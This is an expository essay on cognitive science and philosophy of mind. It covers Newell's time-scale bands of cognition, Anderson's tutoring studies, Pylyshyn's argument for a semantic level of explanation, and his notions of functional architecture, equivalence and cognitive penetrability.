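In *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), Newell remarked that his claim not to have invented the knowledge level had attracted no serious interest. According to his colleague Daniel Bobrow, Newell's main surprise and regret was that nobody had worked out this way of looking at systems in technical detail. Dietterich's definitions are a partial exception, because they made the idea precise enough to identify a kind of learning that the principle of rationality could not predict.

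## Newell's time-scale bands of cognition

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell grouped human actions into four time-scale bands according to how long they take. He linked duration to how well a person's knowledge and goals predict their behaviour. People who have minutes to act mostly do what their knowledge and goals suggest, while what they do in a tenth of a second depends much more on how their brains work.

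The single theory of the mind that Newell was planning had to cover very different durations. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, lists what he tried to explain with Soar, from immediate responses and typing to solving puzzles and the stages by which children come to understand a balance beam. The psychologist John Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, reproduces the scheme:

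| Scale (seconds) | Time unit | System | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | months | none given | Social |
| 10⁶ | weeks | none given | Social |
| 10⁵ | days | none given | Social |
| 10⁴ | hours | task | Rational |
| 10³ | 10 minutes | task | Rational |
| 10² | minutes | task | Rational |
| 10¹ | 10 seconds | unit task | Cognitive |
| 10⁰ | 1 second | operations | Cognitive |
| 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | deliberate act | Cognitive |
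| 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | neural circuit | Biological |
| 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | neuron | Biological |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | organelle (a part of a cell) | Biological |

In a deliberate act, a person recalls a piece of knowledge and uses it to make a choice. Pressing a button is an operation, and correcting a word while editing is a unit task.

### Why each step takes about ten times as long

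An operation at one level consists of several operations at the level below, so it has to take longer. If a system has three components that must each act three times, and all nine actions happen one after another, the whole operation takes nine times as long as one action. In the calculator's four-bit adder, a carry that starts in the right-hand column and travels through all four columns passes through about two gates in each, so the sum is ready after about eight gate delays.

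The factor of ten between levels is closer to a minimum than to a law. A factor of two would leave little for a new level to describe, because a system whose components act only twice can do hardly anything that the components can't do themselves. Much larger factors are possible, since a program can run for billions of clock ticks.

### A hundred steps

Newell used these durations to infer a limit on what the brain can be doing. A driver who sees brake lights ahead can press the pedal within about a second. A neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds to complete one step, so the process behind the driver's response can have only about a hundred steps in a row. This limit, the real-time constraint on cognition, leaves room for only two levels above the neural circuit, with about ten circuit steps in a deliberate act and about ten deliberate acts in the response.

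Ludwig (2005), in *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures*, gives the example of remembering that a dog's name is Baxter. This takes about 100 milliseconds, not counting the time to say the name, which is enough for about ten steps of 10 milliseconds each. At that rate, searching 50,000 remembered items one at a time would take more than eight minutes. Newell and colleagues therefore wanted an architecture that could retrieve any item from memory in roughly constant time. Soar compares the conditions of all its rules with the current situation in parallel, and Newell allowed about 10 milliseconds for a rule to fire.

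The constraint limits the number of steps in a row, but not how much work the brain does in parallel at each step. The limit also depends on the unit we count and the response time. Counting single neurons at 1 millisecond each gives a thousand steps in one second, and a response in half a second gives fifty circuit steps. A method that needs 100,000 steps in a row is too slow on any of these counts. Marr said that a slow serial computer could eventually perform the same tasks as a brain. However, some tasks, such as braking a car, have to be done in time.

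People who build cognitive architectures now use these durations as working assumptions. Ludwig uses them to define cognitive operations as those that take between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) still presents Soar as an attempt to embody the unified theory that Newell called for. Soar now has separate memories for past events and for facts, the two areas its designers had doubts about in 1989.

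### From processing to knowledge

Newell argued that the more time a system has, the more its solutions reflect whatever knowledge it has and the harder its processing is to detect, so we can increasingly describe it by its goals and knowledge alone. For example, someone with one second to multiply 17 by 24 might say "about 400", and her answer depends on which number facts come to mind quickly. With a minute, almost anyone who knows how to multiply will reach 408. One person might add 340 and 68 and another 240 and 168, but we can predict the answer without knowing which method they use.

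Psychologists who want to study the architecture therefore do better with tasks that leave no time for this. Newell and colleagues recommended immediate responses, and also regularities that appear whatever the task. One is the power law of practice,

*T*ₙ = *T*₁*n*^(−α),

where *T*ₙ is the time taken on the *n*th attempt and Ludwig gives α as about 0.4. A task that takes 10 seconds at first takes about 4 seconds on the tenth attempt and 1.6 seconds on the hundredth.

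Newell called the third band "intendedly rational" because people acting at this time scale try to use what they know to reach their goals, but succeed only approximately. More time doesn't remove every limit. For example, nobody has yet worked out whether White can always force a win at chess. Newell and colleagues also listed failures of rationality in decision making among the effects of the architecture, and people can make bad decisions even after an hour's thought. So the claim that behaviour approaches the knowledge level is more plausible for multiplication, where a known method reliably gives the answer, than for problems without such a method.

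*Unified Theories of Cognition*, a Bowdoin College course note on the chapter, points out that the scheme can be used to argue either that neurons are worth studying, because they constrain theories most, or that they aren't, because those constraints matter little for the longer and more interesting kinds of thought.

### Anderson's three theses

According to Anderson, Newell thought that the architecture matters most in the cognitive band, relatively little in the rational band and not at all in the social band. Anderson tested this against education. A semester course takes about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, while psychologists often measure effects of 10 milliseconds. The first is 36 million times the second, a gap of more than seven powers of ten. He asked whether three theses hold across it:

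- Decomposition: learning over 100 hours consists of many small learning events, each involving a small unit of knowledge and a brief period of thought.
- Relevance: paying attention to short events can improve teaching over the long run.
- Modelling: a model built in a cognitive architecture can show how to use information about short events to improve teaching.

Anderson found the best evidence for the three theses at about 10 seconds, the scale of unit tasks, and considered all three supported there. He and his colleagues had built computer tutors for mathematics and programming that divide a course into about 500 if–then rules, such as one for solving an equation by graphing both sides. The tutors run a model of the student, work out which rules would produce each answer, and choose help and practice accordingly. The researchers could predict how well students would write a program from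 how well they had learned the separate rules. Students learned more slowly when the same feedback came later, after larger pieces of work, or when feedback told them only whether they were right.

The next scale is hundreds of milliseconds, the time a glance or a key press takes. Kevin Gluck tracked students' eyes as they used an algebra tutor and found that they didn't read about 40 per cent of its messages. Anderson and Scott Douglass then added spoken prompts. If a student made an error and hadn't looked at the error message for more than a quarter of a second within ten seconds, the tutor said "Read the help message." Students with this tutor reached the same level of mastery 20 per cent faster than students using the same tutor without the prompts. Anderson considered whether the prompts worked only by getting students to read more, but argued that they also changed how students looked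 at the problem. Over four days, only the students without prompts spent less and less time on the formula. He counted this as support for the decomposition and relevance theses, but left the modelling thesis open because no running model of the student had chosen the prompts.

At 10 milliseconds the evidence came from memory experiments. In one, people practised recognizing sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person or place appeared in either one or three sentences, a number that psychologists call its fan. Anderson's own architecture, ACT-R, gives each stored fact an activation *A*, and predicts a recognition time in milliseconds of

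597 + 890*e*^(−*A*).

Practice raises *A* by half the logarithm of the amount of practice, so four times as much practice halves the second term. Each of the three content words adds a third of (1.5 − ln *fan*). If both the person and the place have a fan of three instead of one, *A* falls by ⅔ ln 3 (about 0.73), and the second term roughly doubles. By this formula, a high-fan sentence needs a little over four times as much practice to become as fast as a low-fan one. The predictions correlated with the data at 0.986. Anderson claimed only that decomposition can reach down to effects of 10 milliseconds, not that this proved ACT-R correct.

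It is less clear whether such effects matter in a classroom. Lisa Haverty gave seventh-grade students practice on either the 17 or the 19 times table, then asked them to find patterns in sequences such as 38, 57, 76, which are multiples of 19. They solved 37 per cent of the problems that matched their practice and 21 per cent of the others. In a second study the figures were 35 and 25 per cent. But Haverty didn't use students' response times to choose which facts they practised. Anderson therefore left both relevance and modelling open at this scale.

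The results partly support Newell. Anderson noted that people treat unit tasks as nearly independent, which is why the tutors could follow students without modelling every glance. But the results count against Newell's view that the architecture is irrelevant above the cognitive band. His argument concerns people using knowledge they already have, whereas Anderson's students were still acquiring it, and how fast they learned depended on events lasting less than a second.

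Anderson mentions an opposing view, that learning depends on abrupt reorganizations of knowledge, such as moments of insight. The tutors taught skills that their designers had already divided into rules, so their success is weaker evidence for decomposition in subjects that nobody has managed to divide this way.

### Levels or durations?

Under Newell's definition, the bands are system levels only if each has its own medium, components and laws. West and Shaeen distinguish his bands from his levels by defining a band as a group of neighbouring levels best described in one theoretical vocabulary. In their Lego analogy, combining small shapes into larger ones makes a new level, but we still describe the result in terms of shapes. If the larger shapes form a working computer, we also need a vocabulary of information processing, and this new vocabulary marks a new band.

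The lower half of the table fits this account well. Neurons are components of neural circuits, and both belong to neuroscience. The cognitive band introduces a new vocabulary of symbols and choices. In the rational band, however, all three rows contain the word "task" and differ only in duration. Newell names no components that would make a ten-minute task a different kind of system from a two-minute one. The band as a whole corresponds to the knowledge level, but its rows are not levels in the sense of his 1980 address.

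Duration can't define a band. A broken bone takes weeks to heal, but healing isn't a social process. Anderson puts 100 hours of learning in the social band, though a student could spend those hours alone with a computer. Practice can also shorten a task from a minute to a few seconds, as chunking does for Soar.

The knowledge level has no time scale. A chess program may choose a move in a few milliseconds, and we can still predict the move from its knowledge and goals. In people, the link between knowledge-level description and actions lasting minutes depends on the speed of their neurons. If a brain ran the same processes ten times faster, each row above the neurons would move down by one power of ten, and knowledge-level description would work just as well. How long a person's action takes is therefore good evidence about which description will succeed, but it doesn't supply the content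 of that description.

### Does the social band have its own laws?

Newell was tentative about the social band. He asked why the rational band shouldn't extend upwards, so that one body of knowledge and one set of goals could explain what a group does. He doubted that it extends that far, because people exchange information much more slowly than the parts of one brain do. Suppose one employee of a firm knows that its usual supplier has closed, and another knows that an order must go out today. If they don't talk, the firm sends the order to the closed supplier. An agent that knew both facts would not, so the principle of rationality fails for the firm even though it may hold for each employee.

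The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, however, studied a naval ship whose crew sailed it together although no individual knew everything needed to do so. West and Shaeen conclude that we can describe some organized groups at the knowledge level, though perhaps only weakly. This conclusion extends the laws of the rational band to such groups without adding new laws.

They suggest that culture, as a higher level, might supply the goals that individuals pursue, through shared tastes or grand stories about what is best for humanity. They present this as speculation and don't say which goals a culture will produce or when. Newell warned that people are components of any social system and so tend to see their own dynamics in it. A claim that a culture "wants" something needs more support than the fact that it is easy to say, as does the sailor's claim about the wind.

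## Pylyshyn's argument that physics misses generalizations about content

Pylyshyn's main reason for believing in a level of description was that it has generalizations that no lower-level description can express. He used this test to argue that people have a level at which the content of their states explains what they do.

Pylyshyn's levels are the physical or biological level, the symbol (or syntactic) level and the semantic level. In his 1998 notes, he illustrated them with a computer that runs a model of the economy and makes a bad forecast. If the power failed halfway through, the explanation is electrical. If the program contains a bug, the explanation is about the codes that the machine stores and the operations it performs on them. If the program ran exactly as intended but the model left out, say, a rise in the price of oil, the explanation is about the economy, which the codes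 represent.

People's behaviour divides in a similar way. Biology explains why alcohol slows our reactions, but to explain why we turn up to a lecture we have to mention what we believe and want.

Pylyshyn proposed an earlier version of this idea, the "proprietary vocabulary hypothesis", in *Computation and cognition*. A vocabulary is proprietary if it belongs to one science, as "supply" and "demand" belong to economics. The hypothesis is that perceiving, reasoning and acting have a vocabulary of their own, which in 1980 consisted of terms for symbols and rules. Pylyshyn's 1984 book adds a separate "cognitive vocabulary" for content, which closely resembles everyday talk of beliefs and goals. It applies only to processes that a person's beliefs and goals can alter, which his test of cognitive penetrability is meant to detect.

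### A passer-by makes a call

De la Rubia Guijarro (2012), in *Los orígenes del problema de la articulación de niveles en el cognitivismo*, retells an example from Pylyshyn's 1984 book in which a man sees an accident and telephones for help. We explain the call by saying that the man believes someone is hurt, wants that person to get help and knows that a call will bring it. This explanation also lets us predict what he will do. If the accident happens in New York and he has pressed 9 and then 1, we can be almost certain that he will press 1 again, even if we know nothing about his nerves and muscles.

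He might instead have heard the crash from around a corner, or a child might have run up and told him about the accident. He could also have called by speaking to his phone or by asking a shopkeeper to ring. Three ways of finding out and three ways of calling make nine sequences of events. One statement about what he believes and wants covers all nine, even though they begin with light or sound and end with movements of the fingers, the mouth or the legs.

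The physical scene can also stay the same while his behaviour changes. If he thinks the crash is part of a film shoot, he will probably stop and watch.

Even behaviourists, the psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning mental states, rely on generalizations about content. Pylyshyn pointed out that they recruit people for experiments by putting up posters that offer money or course credit. They expect a poster to work because of what it means, and would expect the same of a differently worded poster with the same meaning. Unlimited sentences can have that meaning, and they share no physical property that distinguishes them from other sentences.

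### The argument in steps

Pylyshyn's reasoning about the passer-by has roughly these steps:

1. People who believe that someone is hurt, want that person to get help and know how to call for it will usually call.
2. The events that produce this belief have no physical property in common that distinguishes them from other events, and neither do the movements that make up the call.
3. A science can state a regularity only if it has terms for the classes of events that the regularity connects.
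4. So physics cannot state this regularity, although it can describe every instance of it.
5. A vocabulary of symbols cannot state it either, because different symbols can have the same content.
6. If a system's behaviour shows a real regularity that only one vocabulary can state, that vocabulary describes a genuine level of the system's organization.
7. So people have a semantic level, at which we explain their behaviour by what their states represent.

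The regularity about calling has to cover what people would do in circumstances that have not arisen, as well as what they have done. Pylyshyn made this point about the audience at one of his own lectures. They came because they believed there would be a talk, and they would have stayed away if they had learned that he had not arrived, or that a bomb scare had emptied the building. There are endlessly many such cases, and we can work out what would happen in each from what the audience would then believe.

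One of Pylyshyn's own examples overstates the claim that the events have nothing physical in common. Yellow light can be a single wavelength of 580 nanometres or a mixture of 530 and 650, and either one looks orange when mixed with red light. Pylyshyn concluded that the law of colour mixing is about how lights look and not about their physical properties. But the two yellow lights share the physical property of affecting the three types of cone cell in the eye in the same way, so a physiologist can state the law in terms of cone cells. The accident is a better example, because the sight of a crash and a child's words have no such common effect on the sense organs. Any common effect is deeper in the brain and depends on what the passer-by already knows, including the child's language.

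Ships in aerial photographs are a similar case. Pylyshyn (1987) explains in *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge* that no pattern of size and shape reliably identifies them, because the ships, the light and the season all vary. Experts find them by using what they know, for example that ships are usually in water near docks.

Pylyshyn's claim that physics cannot state generalizations about content depends on what we count as a physical term. The philosopher Randall Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, discusses photosynthesis, which physically very different organisms carry out. A physicist could in principle refer to all of them with an endless list of the form "this arrangement of atoms, or that one, or that one". Campbell is sure no physics paper will ever contain such a term. The list would also be useless for prediction, because someone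 who met a new organism would have to know what photosynthesis is before deciding whether to add it. Similarly, we could not use a list of all the sights and sounds that have made people believe an accident had happened to decide whether the next sound belongs on it.

Some everyday talk about beliefs doesn't describe a genuine level. Pylyshyn argued that saying a thermostat turns on the heating because it believes the room is cold adds no level, since an electrical and mechanical description captures everything regular about a thermostat. But it is harder to show that no other vocabulary could ever state a regularity than to show that we don't have one yet. Campbell points out that if theories about representations predict behaviour better than their rivals, this may only show that we are bad at inventing rivals. He also explains his chess computer's moves by saying that it thought he would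 double his rooks, although he doesn't believe that it thinks.

### How content has effects

King Arthur's knights rode out because they were looking for the Holy Grail. This explanation mentions the Grail, but the Grail may never have existed, and something that doesn't exist can't cause the knights to ride out. Explaining a calculator's behavior in terms of numbers raises the same problem, because numbers are not among its parts.

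Pylyshyn answered that the system contains physical codes for these things. The knights had a code for the Grail in their heads, and the code existed even if the Grail did not. A code's physical form determines what it causes, so differences in content can affect behaviour, provided they come with the physical differences he required.

Logic shows how this can produce sensible results. If we know that John is married to Mary or to Susan, and then learn that he isn't married to Susan, we conclude that he is married to Mary. Pylyshyn noted that the inference has the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", and that it works whatever P and Q mean. A machine can carry it out by comparing the shapes of expressions. It finds an expression with "or" in the middle, checks whether it also holds "not" followed by the right-hand part, and if so copies out the left-hand part. The new expression will be true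 if the first two are, although the machine never uses the fact that they are about a marriage.

A toy version of the passer-by works the same way. Suppose his brain stores the code HURT(driver) when he sees the crash, hears it or learns of it from the child. Suppose his brain also has a rule that starts a call whenever a code of the form HURT(*x*) appears. If he thinks he is watching a film shoot, his brain stores ACTING(driver) instead, which doesn't trigger the rule, so he doesn't call.

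Computers that reason in this way show that a system can obey physical laws at every step while its behaviour also makes sense in terms of what its codes represent. They don't show what makes HURT a code for injury. According to de la Rubia Guijarro, Pylyshyn said he was not trying to solve the puzzle of meaning, only to describe how cognitive scientists use the idea of content and why they are justified in using it.

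de la Rubia Guijarro argues that the scheme contradicts itself. If the symbols really encode the content, then the semantic level reduces to the symbol level and we can do without it. If we can't do without it, the symbols don't really encode the content. But the encoding only guarantees that each particular call has a cause at the symbol level. It doesn't follow that a single statement about symbols covers all the calls, any more than a single statement about metal covers all payments because some people pay with coins.

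### Money and the special sciences

Jerry Fodor had already used money to make this point in *Special Sciences* (1974). According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Fodor noted that monetary exchanges can involve strings of shell beads, banknotes or a signature on a cheque. The exchanges are all physical events, but they have nothing interesting in common physically. To reduce economics to physics, we would have to match each kind of thing in economics with a kind of thing in physics, and "beads or banknotes or signatures or ..." is not a physical kind. Fodor concluded that the special sciences (all sciences except basic physics) can have laws of their own even if everything that happens is physical.

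Pylyshyn's argument about the passer-by follows the same pattern, and in 1998 he used Gresham's law as an example himself. But Fodor's argument doesn't involve content. Geologists have laws about mountains and rivers, which vary a great deal physically and don't represent anything. If Fodor is right, psychology can have its own vocabulary, but that vocabulary might consist of symbols and rules, as Pylyshyn proposed in 1980. To show that psychology also needs a vocabulary of content, Pylyshyn had to argue that symbols are not enough.

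### Can one law cover many physical kinds?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used the physical variety of special-science kinds to argue against Fodor. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), his example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examine a thousand pieces of jade, find that they are all green and then discover that they were all jadeite. We now have good evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. So "jade is green" is not a law, because a law has to let us infer from examined cases to unexamined ones.

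Kim thought that the same applies to mental states. If pain is an entirely different kind of physical state in people and in octopuses, then we can't learn anything about octopus pain from evidence about human pain. There may be laws of human pain and laws of octopus pain, and researchers could reduce each set to the physiology of the species, but there are no laws of pain in general. This would be a problem for Pylyshyn, because the more varied the physical basis of the belief that someone is hurt, the less reason we have to expect everyone who holds it to behave alike.

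But some properties with more than one physical basis do support laws. Campbell says that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but that a plasma has no molecules, so its temperature must be something else. Yet in both cases heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. Kim could reply that physicists have a more general definition of temperature, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and that this explains why the law covers both. Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that pain, unlike jade, is not just a list of physical kinds, but he admitted that he didn't know why such different physical systems should obey the same higher-level laws.

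We can find a partial answer in pocket calculators. If we test fifty models with different circuits and they all give 5 for 2 + 3, we can be confident that the fifty-first will too, because manufacturers reject any design that gets sums wrong, even though the circuits may have little in common. Learning may play a similar role for beliefs. Other people will correct a child who ignores the fact that someone is hurt, however the child's brain encodes that fact. So evidence about people who saw accidents can support a prediction about people who only heard about them, even if their brains use different codes.

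This reply works best for people, who learn in similar ways from similar surroundings. But Pylyshyn also proposed that people and some computers belong to one natural kind, the "cognizer", and compared this with the discovery that the planets and falling stones obey the same laws. We would need separate evidence for that proposal, because a computer may have learned in a very different way from people, or its programmers may have written its rules by hand.

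### Are symbols enough?

A rule that turns "P or Q" and "not Q" into "P" is a generalization about thinking that doesn't mention content. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that psychologists could state all their laws this way, as laws about how symbols interact. He called this the syntactic theory of mind. Stich accepted that people have states that play the part of beliefs, but thought classifying them by content was a bad idea. As Campbell summarizes him, classifying them by content is sometimes too fine for explaining behaviour and sometimes too coarse.

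Stich's best-known case is Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to say whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. A theory about symbols doesn't have to settle this. It can describe her as still having a certain sentence stored in memory but having lost most of the others it used to interact with, and predict from this what she would and would not infer.

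The way researchers build models also seems to support Stich. The philosopher John Haugeland's "formalist's motto" is that if a system follows the right formal rules, the meaning takes care of itself. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* doubts on these grounds that the semantic level is distinct in practice, because a computer model produces sensible answers entirely by following rules about symbols.

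de la Rubia Guijarro gives two reasons why Pylyshyn refused to drop content. One is that a symbol does nothing until some mechanism reads it and acts on it, so a list of a system's symbols leaves out part of the explanation. That is true, but the mechanism can respond to the shape of the symbol alone, so this is no reason to mention content.

The other reason is that different codes can have the same content. One code might be longer, for instance, and take more time to process or lead to particular mistakes. Symbol-level laws would explain those differences, but not why people with either code do the same thing. If one passer-by stores HURT(driver) and another stores BLESSÉ(conducteur), a law about the first code doesn't cover the second. Stich could write a separate law for each code, but he would be making a list, as the physicist did with photosynthesis.

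He could also group the codes by the role they play in people's heads. But if he describes that role as "the code that people form when they learn of an injury, and that leads them to call for help", he has brought back much of what the word "content" was for, because he has mentioned injuries and help. If he mentions only how a code interacts with other codes, the interactions will differ from one person to the next, because people have different beliefs about accidents.

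So Pylyshyn's reply depends on how much codes vary between people. If everybody's brain used the same code for the same thought, Stich's laws would cover everyone. Nobody has shown that brains do this, and people understand news of an accident in hundreds of languages, which gives some reason to doubt it. Mrs T is still a problem for Pylyshyn, because her case suggests that descriptions in terms of content work only for people whose beliefs mostly fit together. This limits the semantic level but doesn't eliminate it. Newell similarly accepted that the knowledge level is an approximation.

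### Are these regularities good laws?

Eliminativists think that everyday psychology is a false theory, and that a better science will drop the word "belief" just as chemists dropped "phlogiston", their name for a substance they once thought burning things gave off. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland complained that everyday psychology has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and can't explain sleep, mental illness, creativity or how we learn. If he is right, the regularity about the passer-by is a rough rule of thumb, and it doesn't matter much that physics can't state it.

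Pylyshyn would agree that beliefs don't explain everything on Churchland's list. He thought that physiology explains why lack of sleep makes people irritable, and he didn't count this as a failure of the semantic level, any more than physicists count it as a failure that they can't explain why one part of a table is dustier than another. He also expected that psychologists might have to give up some everyday terms, such as "voluntary" and "conscious". But he claimed that a successful psychology will need "believes" and terms for what people believe, because the predictions we make with them are more reliable than most predictions in scientific psychology.

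People who believe someone is hurt don't always call for help. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), each participant sat alone in a room, talking to other people over an intercom, and heard one of them apparently have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the participants who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 per cent reported the seizure before the voice was cut off, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four other people could hear.

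The experiment shows that the simple regularity is not a strict law, but the improved version it supports is still about what people believe. The four other listeners didn't exist, so they can't have caused the difference. The experimenters could also have convinced participants that others were listening by playing voices, showing them a list of names or just telling them. A future neuroscience that predicted both percentages without mentioning beliefs, as an eliminativist may hope for, would have to explain why methods that differ so much physically have the same effect. Its terms would have to group these methods without mentioning what the participants took them to mean.

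## Functional architecture and cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn used the term functional architecture for the fixed basic operations and resources on which a system's algorithms run. He held that a person's beliefs and goals can alter the processes that run on this architecture, but not the architecture itself. He needed a way to tell the two apart, because a theorist who can freely choose a model's basic operations can make it produce almost any behaviour.

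### Why an algorithm needs a fixed base

An algorithm is a series of steps, and each step has to be something the machine can already do. "Find Anna's number" is one step on a machine that can fetch an item by its name, but a long search on a machine that can only read through a list. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, Pylyshyn concludes that there is no neutral way to describe a cognitive process, because every algorithm presumes some architecture. So a program that reproduces what people do isn't yet a model of how they do it, because engineers chose the basic operations it runs on for commercial and technical reasons.

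A model of a chess player whose only basic operation was "find the winning move" would choose good moves without explaining how the player finds them. Newell and Simon met a milder form of this problem in 1972, when they asked people to think aloud while solving problems and tried to work out what operations those people were using. If the operations are too large, the problem solving happens inside them and goes unexplained. If they are too small, the choice of each one looks arbitrary, because the reason for it lies in a larger plan that the description has broken up.

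Pylyshyn required that a basic operation not need an explanation in terms of beliefs, goals and inferences. Psychologists hold the architecture fixed in order to explain how a change in someone's beliefs changes what they do. If a supposedly basic operation also changed with those beliefs, we would have to explain it by rules that run on further operations, and those would be the real architecture. In *Computation and cognition*, he complained that many models of the time broke this requirement.

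A regular pattern in a system's behaviour need not come from its architecture. In *Mental imagery* (2002), Pylyshyn describes a box that sends out long and short pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except after the sequence long, short, long, short. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for I, one for E, and the longer sequence for C, and English spelling puts I before E except after C. Studying the wiring would not explain the pattern. If the box began to send words in another language, the pattern could change without any change to the wiring.

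### Weak, strong and complexity equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A calculator that adds by counting is weakly equivalent to one that adds column by column. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on architectures with matching basic operations. Pylyshyn wanted models of the mind to be strongly equivalent to people.

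Sceptics objected that psychologists observe only behaviour, so they can never establish more than weak equivalence. Pylyshyn answered that some behaviour is evidence about how people produce the rest. If a child says that 8 + 5 is 13, a model of the child should give the same answer. If the child takes longer over larger numbers, the extra time is evidence about how the child adds. A model that calculated a predicted time and printed it beside the answer would match both observations, but it wouldn't explain why larger numbers take longer.

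This kind of evidence bears on complexity equivalence. Two algorithms are complexity-equivalent if their use of resources, such as steps, time or memory, varies in the same way with the properties of the input. The total amount used doesn't matter, since it depends on the machine.

Pylyshyn's example is looking up an entry in a table. In hash coding, a program calculates a location from the entry's name, for instance by adding up codes for its letters, and goes straight there. On a register machine, which can fetch whatever is at a given location in one operation, the lookup takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine stores everything on a tape and moves along it one cell at a time. It can imitate the register machine and find the same entries, but Pylyshyn says that the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of entries. The two machines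 are therefore weakly equivalent but not complexity-equivalent. Only the register machine runs the hash-coding algorithm directly, while the Turing machine runs a program that imitates registers.

Pylyshyn allowed a theorist to treat a fixed series of steps as one basic operation, but not a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input. A calculator's basic operations could therefore include adding the digits in one column, but not adding whole numbers of any length if the time this takes grows with the number of columns.

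Complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. It is also stricter in one respect than the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". A program that searches a list from the top and one that searches it from the bottom take different times to find a given item, so they are not complexity-equivalent, although many computer scientists would say they use the same algorithm.

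Reaction times can show how a person's mental steps vary with the input, but only if time goes up with the number of steps. In a computer, an answer may be late because the arm of a disk drive had farther to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. Pylyshyn thought that regularities of about 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation probably came from the basic operations. Saul Sternberg found a regularity in this range in 1966, when he had people memorize a few digits and then decide whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the reaction time.

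Longer response times are harder to interpret because people can imitate other systems. For example, a person could carry out a Turing machine's steps with pencil and paper, taking the same time over each. A psychologist who timed this person would learn about Turing machines but very little about people.

### The penetrability criterion

Pylyshyn considered cognitive penetrability the more fundamental test. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he calls a system cognitively penetrable if the function it computes is "sensitive, in a semantically coherent way, to the organism's goals and beliefs". This has two parts:

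- The process follows one function when the person believes one thing and a different function when the person believes another.
- The difference between the functions bears a logical or rational relation to what the beliefs are about.

Suppose someone imagines pushing a crate across a floor, and the imagined crate slows down when we say it is full of lead. A belief that something is heavy is a reason to expect it to move slowly, so the change is coherent with the belief. The process that moves the imagined crate is therefore penetrable, and an explanation of it has to mention what the person believes about weight.

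A drug can also slow someone's thinking, but the change follows from the drug's chemistry and not from the content of any belief, even if the person took the drug because of a belief. Pylyshyn compared such cases to a robot that replaces its own faulty chips. The robot's program explains why it reaches for a new chip, but the effect of the replacement depends on which chip was in the storage bin. The architecture can thus change, as it does when infants mature and perhaps when people fall ill or practise something for a long time, but not in the way that behaviour changes when someone learns a new fact.

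Critics objected that thoughts affect the body too. In one example, a man's stomach secretes acid when he learns that the tax authorities will audit him, so digestion seems penetrable. Pylyshyn replied that the same news would probably have no such effect on someone who thought the auditors were awarding prizes for well-kept books. The news leads by inference to a state such as feeling threatened, and this step is penetrable. A fixed link, which he called a transducer, then connects that state to the biochemical process that secretes acid. The transducer gives the same output for the same input, whatever else the person believes.

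Blushing works in the same way. A man who realizes that he has called his boss "Mum" may blush, and his embarrassment depends on what he knows about bosses and mothers. But the widening of the blood vessels in his face has no logical relation to the word "Mum", and he would blush in the same way over a tear in his trousers.

Deciding whether an effect is coherent takes judgement, which critics saw as a weakness of the test. Pylyshyn replied that every psychological experiment with instructions depends on the same judgement. The experimenter assumes that participants press the left-hand button because they understood the instructions, not because of how loudly someone read them out.

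### Why the test works in one direction

If a process is penetrable, we have to explain it at least partly by inferences from beliefs, so it can't be a basic operation. Some of its parts will still be basic, since something has to carry out the inferences.

Failing to find penetration proves much less than finding it. Perhaps nobody has tried the relevant belief, or the belief is so entrenched that an experimenter can't change it. A process may also be complicated and yet unaffected by beliefs. Marr and Poggio's stereo algorithms pass through many intermediate states as they match two images, but the viewer's beliefs about the scene play no part. Pylyshyn's definition of a basic operation excludes any process with intermediate representations, so an impenetrable process need not be basic. He warned in 1984 that complexity equivalence and penetrability might not identify the same architecture.

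A positive result can mislead too, because psychologists observe the whole person and not the component that interests them. If people report seeing the letter A more often when they expect it, the expectation may have changed how they see the letter or only how they guess when it is unclear. Much of the dispute about vision concerns this difficulty.

### Scanning an imagined island

Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser published a well-known experiment on mental images in 1978. Participants learned a map of a fictional island by drawing it until they could place seven landmarks accurately. Then they closed their eyes, imagined the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line as fast as possible, and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven landmarks form 21 pairs, all at different distances.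 The average response time increased almost linearly with distance on the map (r = 0.97). When participants only had to say whether the second landmark was on the map, and didn't have to use the image, distance didn't affect their response time.

Kosslyn and his colleagues took the result to show that mental images preserve distances, as pictures do. If this is a property of the functional architecture, scanning a larger part of an image takes longer because there is more of it to scan.

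Pylyshyn thought that the instructions produced the result. The experimenters had asked people to imagine a moving speck, and people know that a speck takes longer to travel farther. The subjects could have used this tacit knowledge, which people may be unable to state, to make the imagined journey last as long as a real one would.

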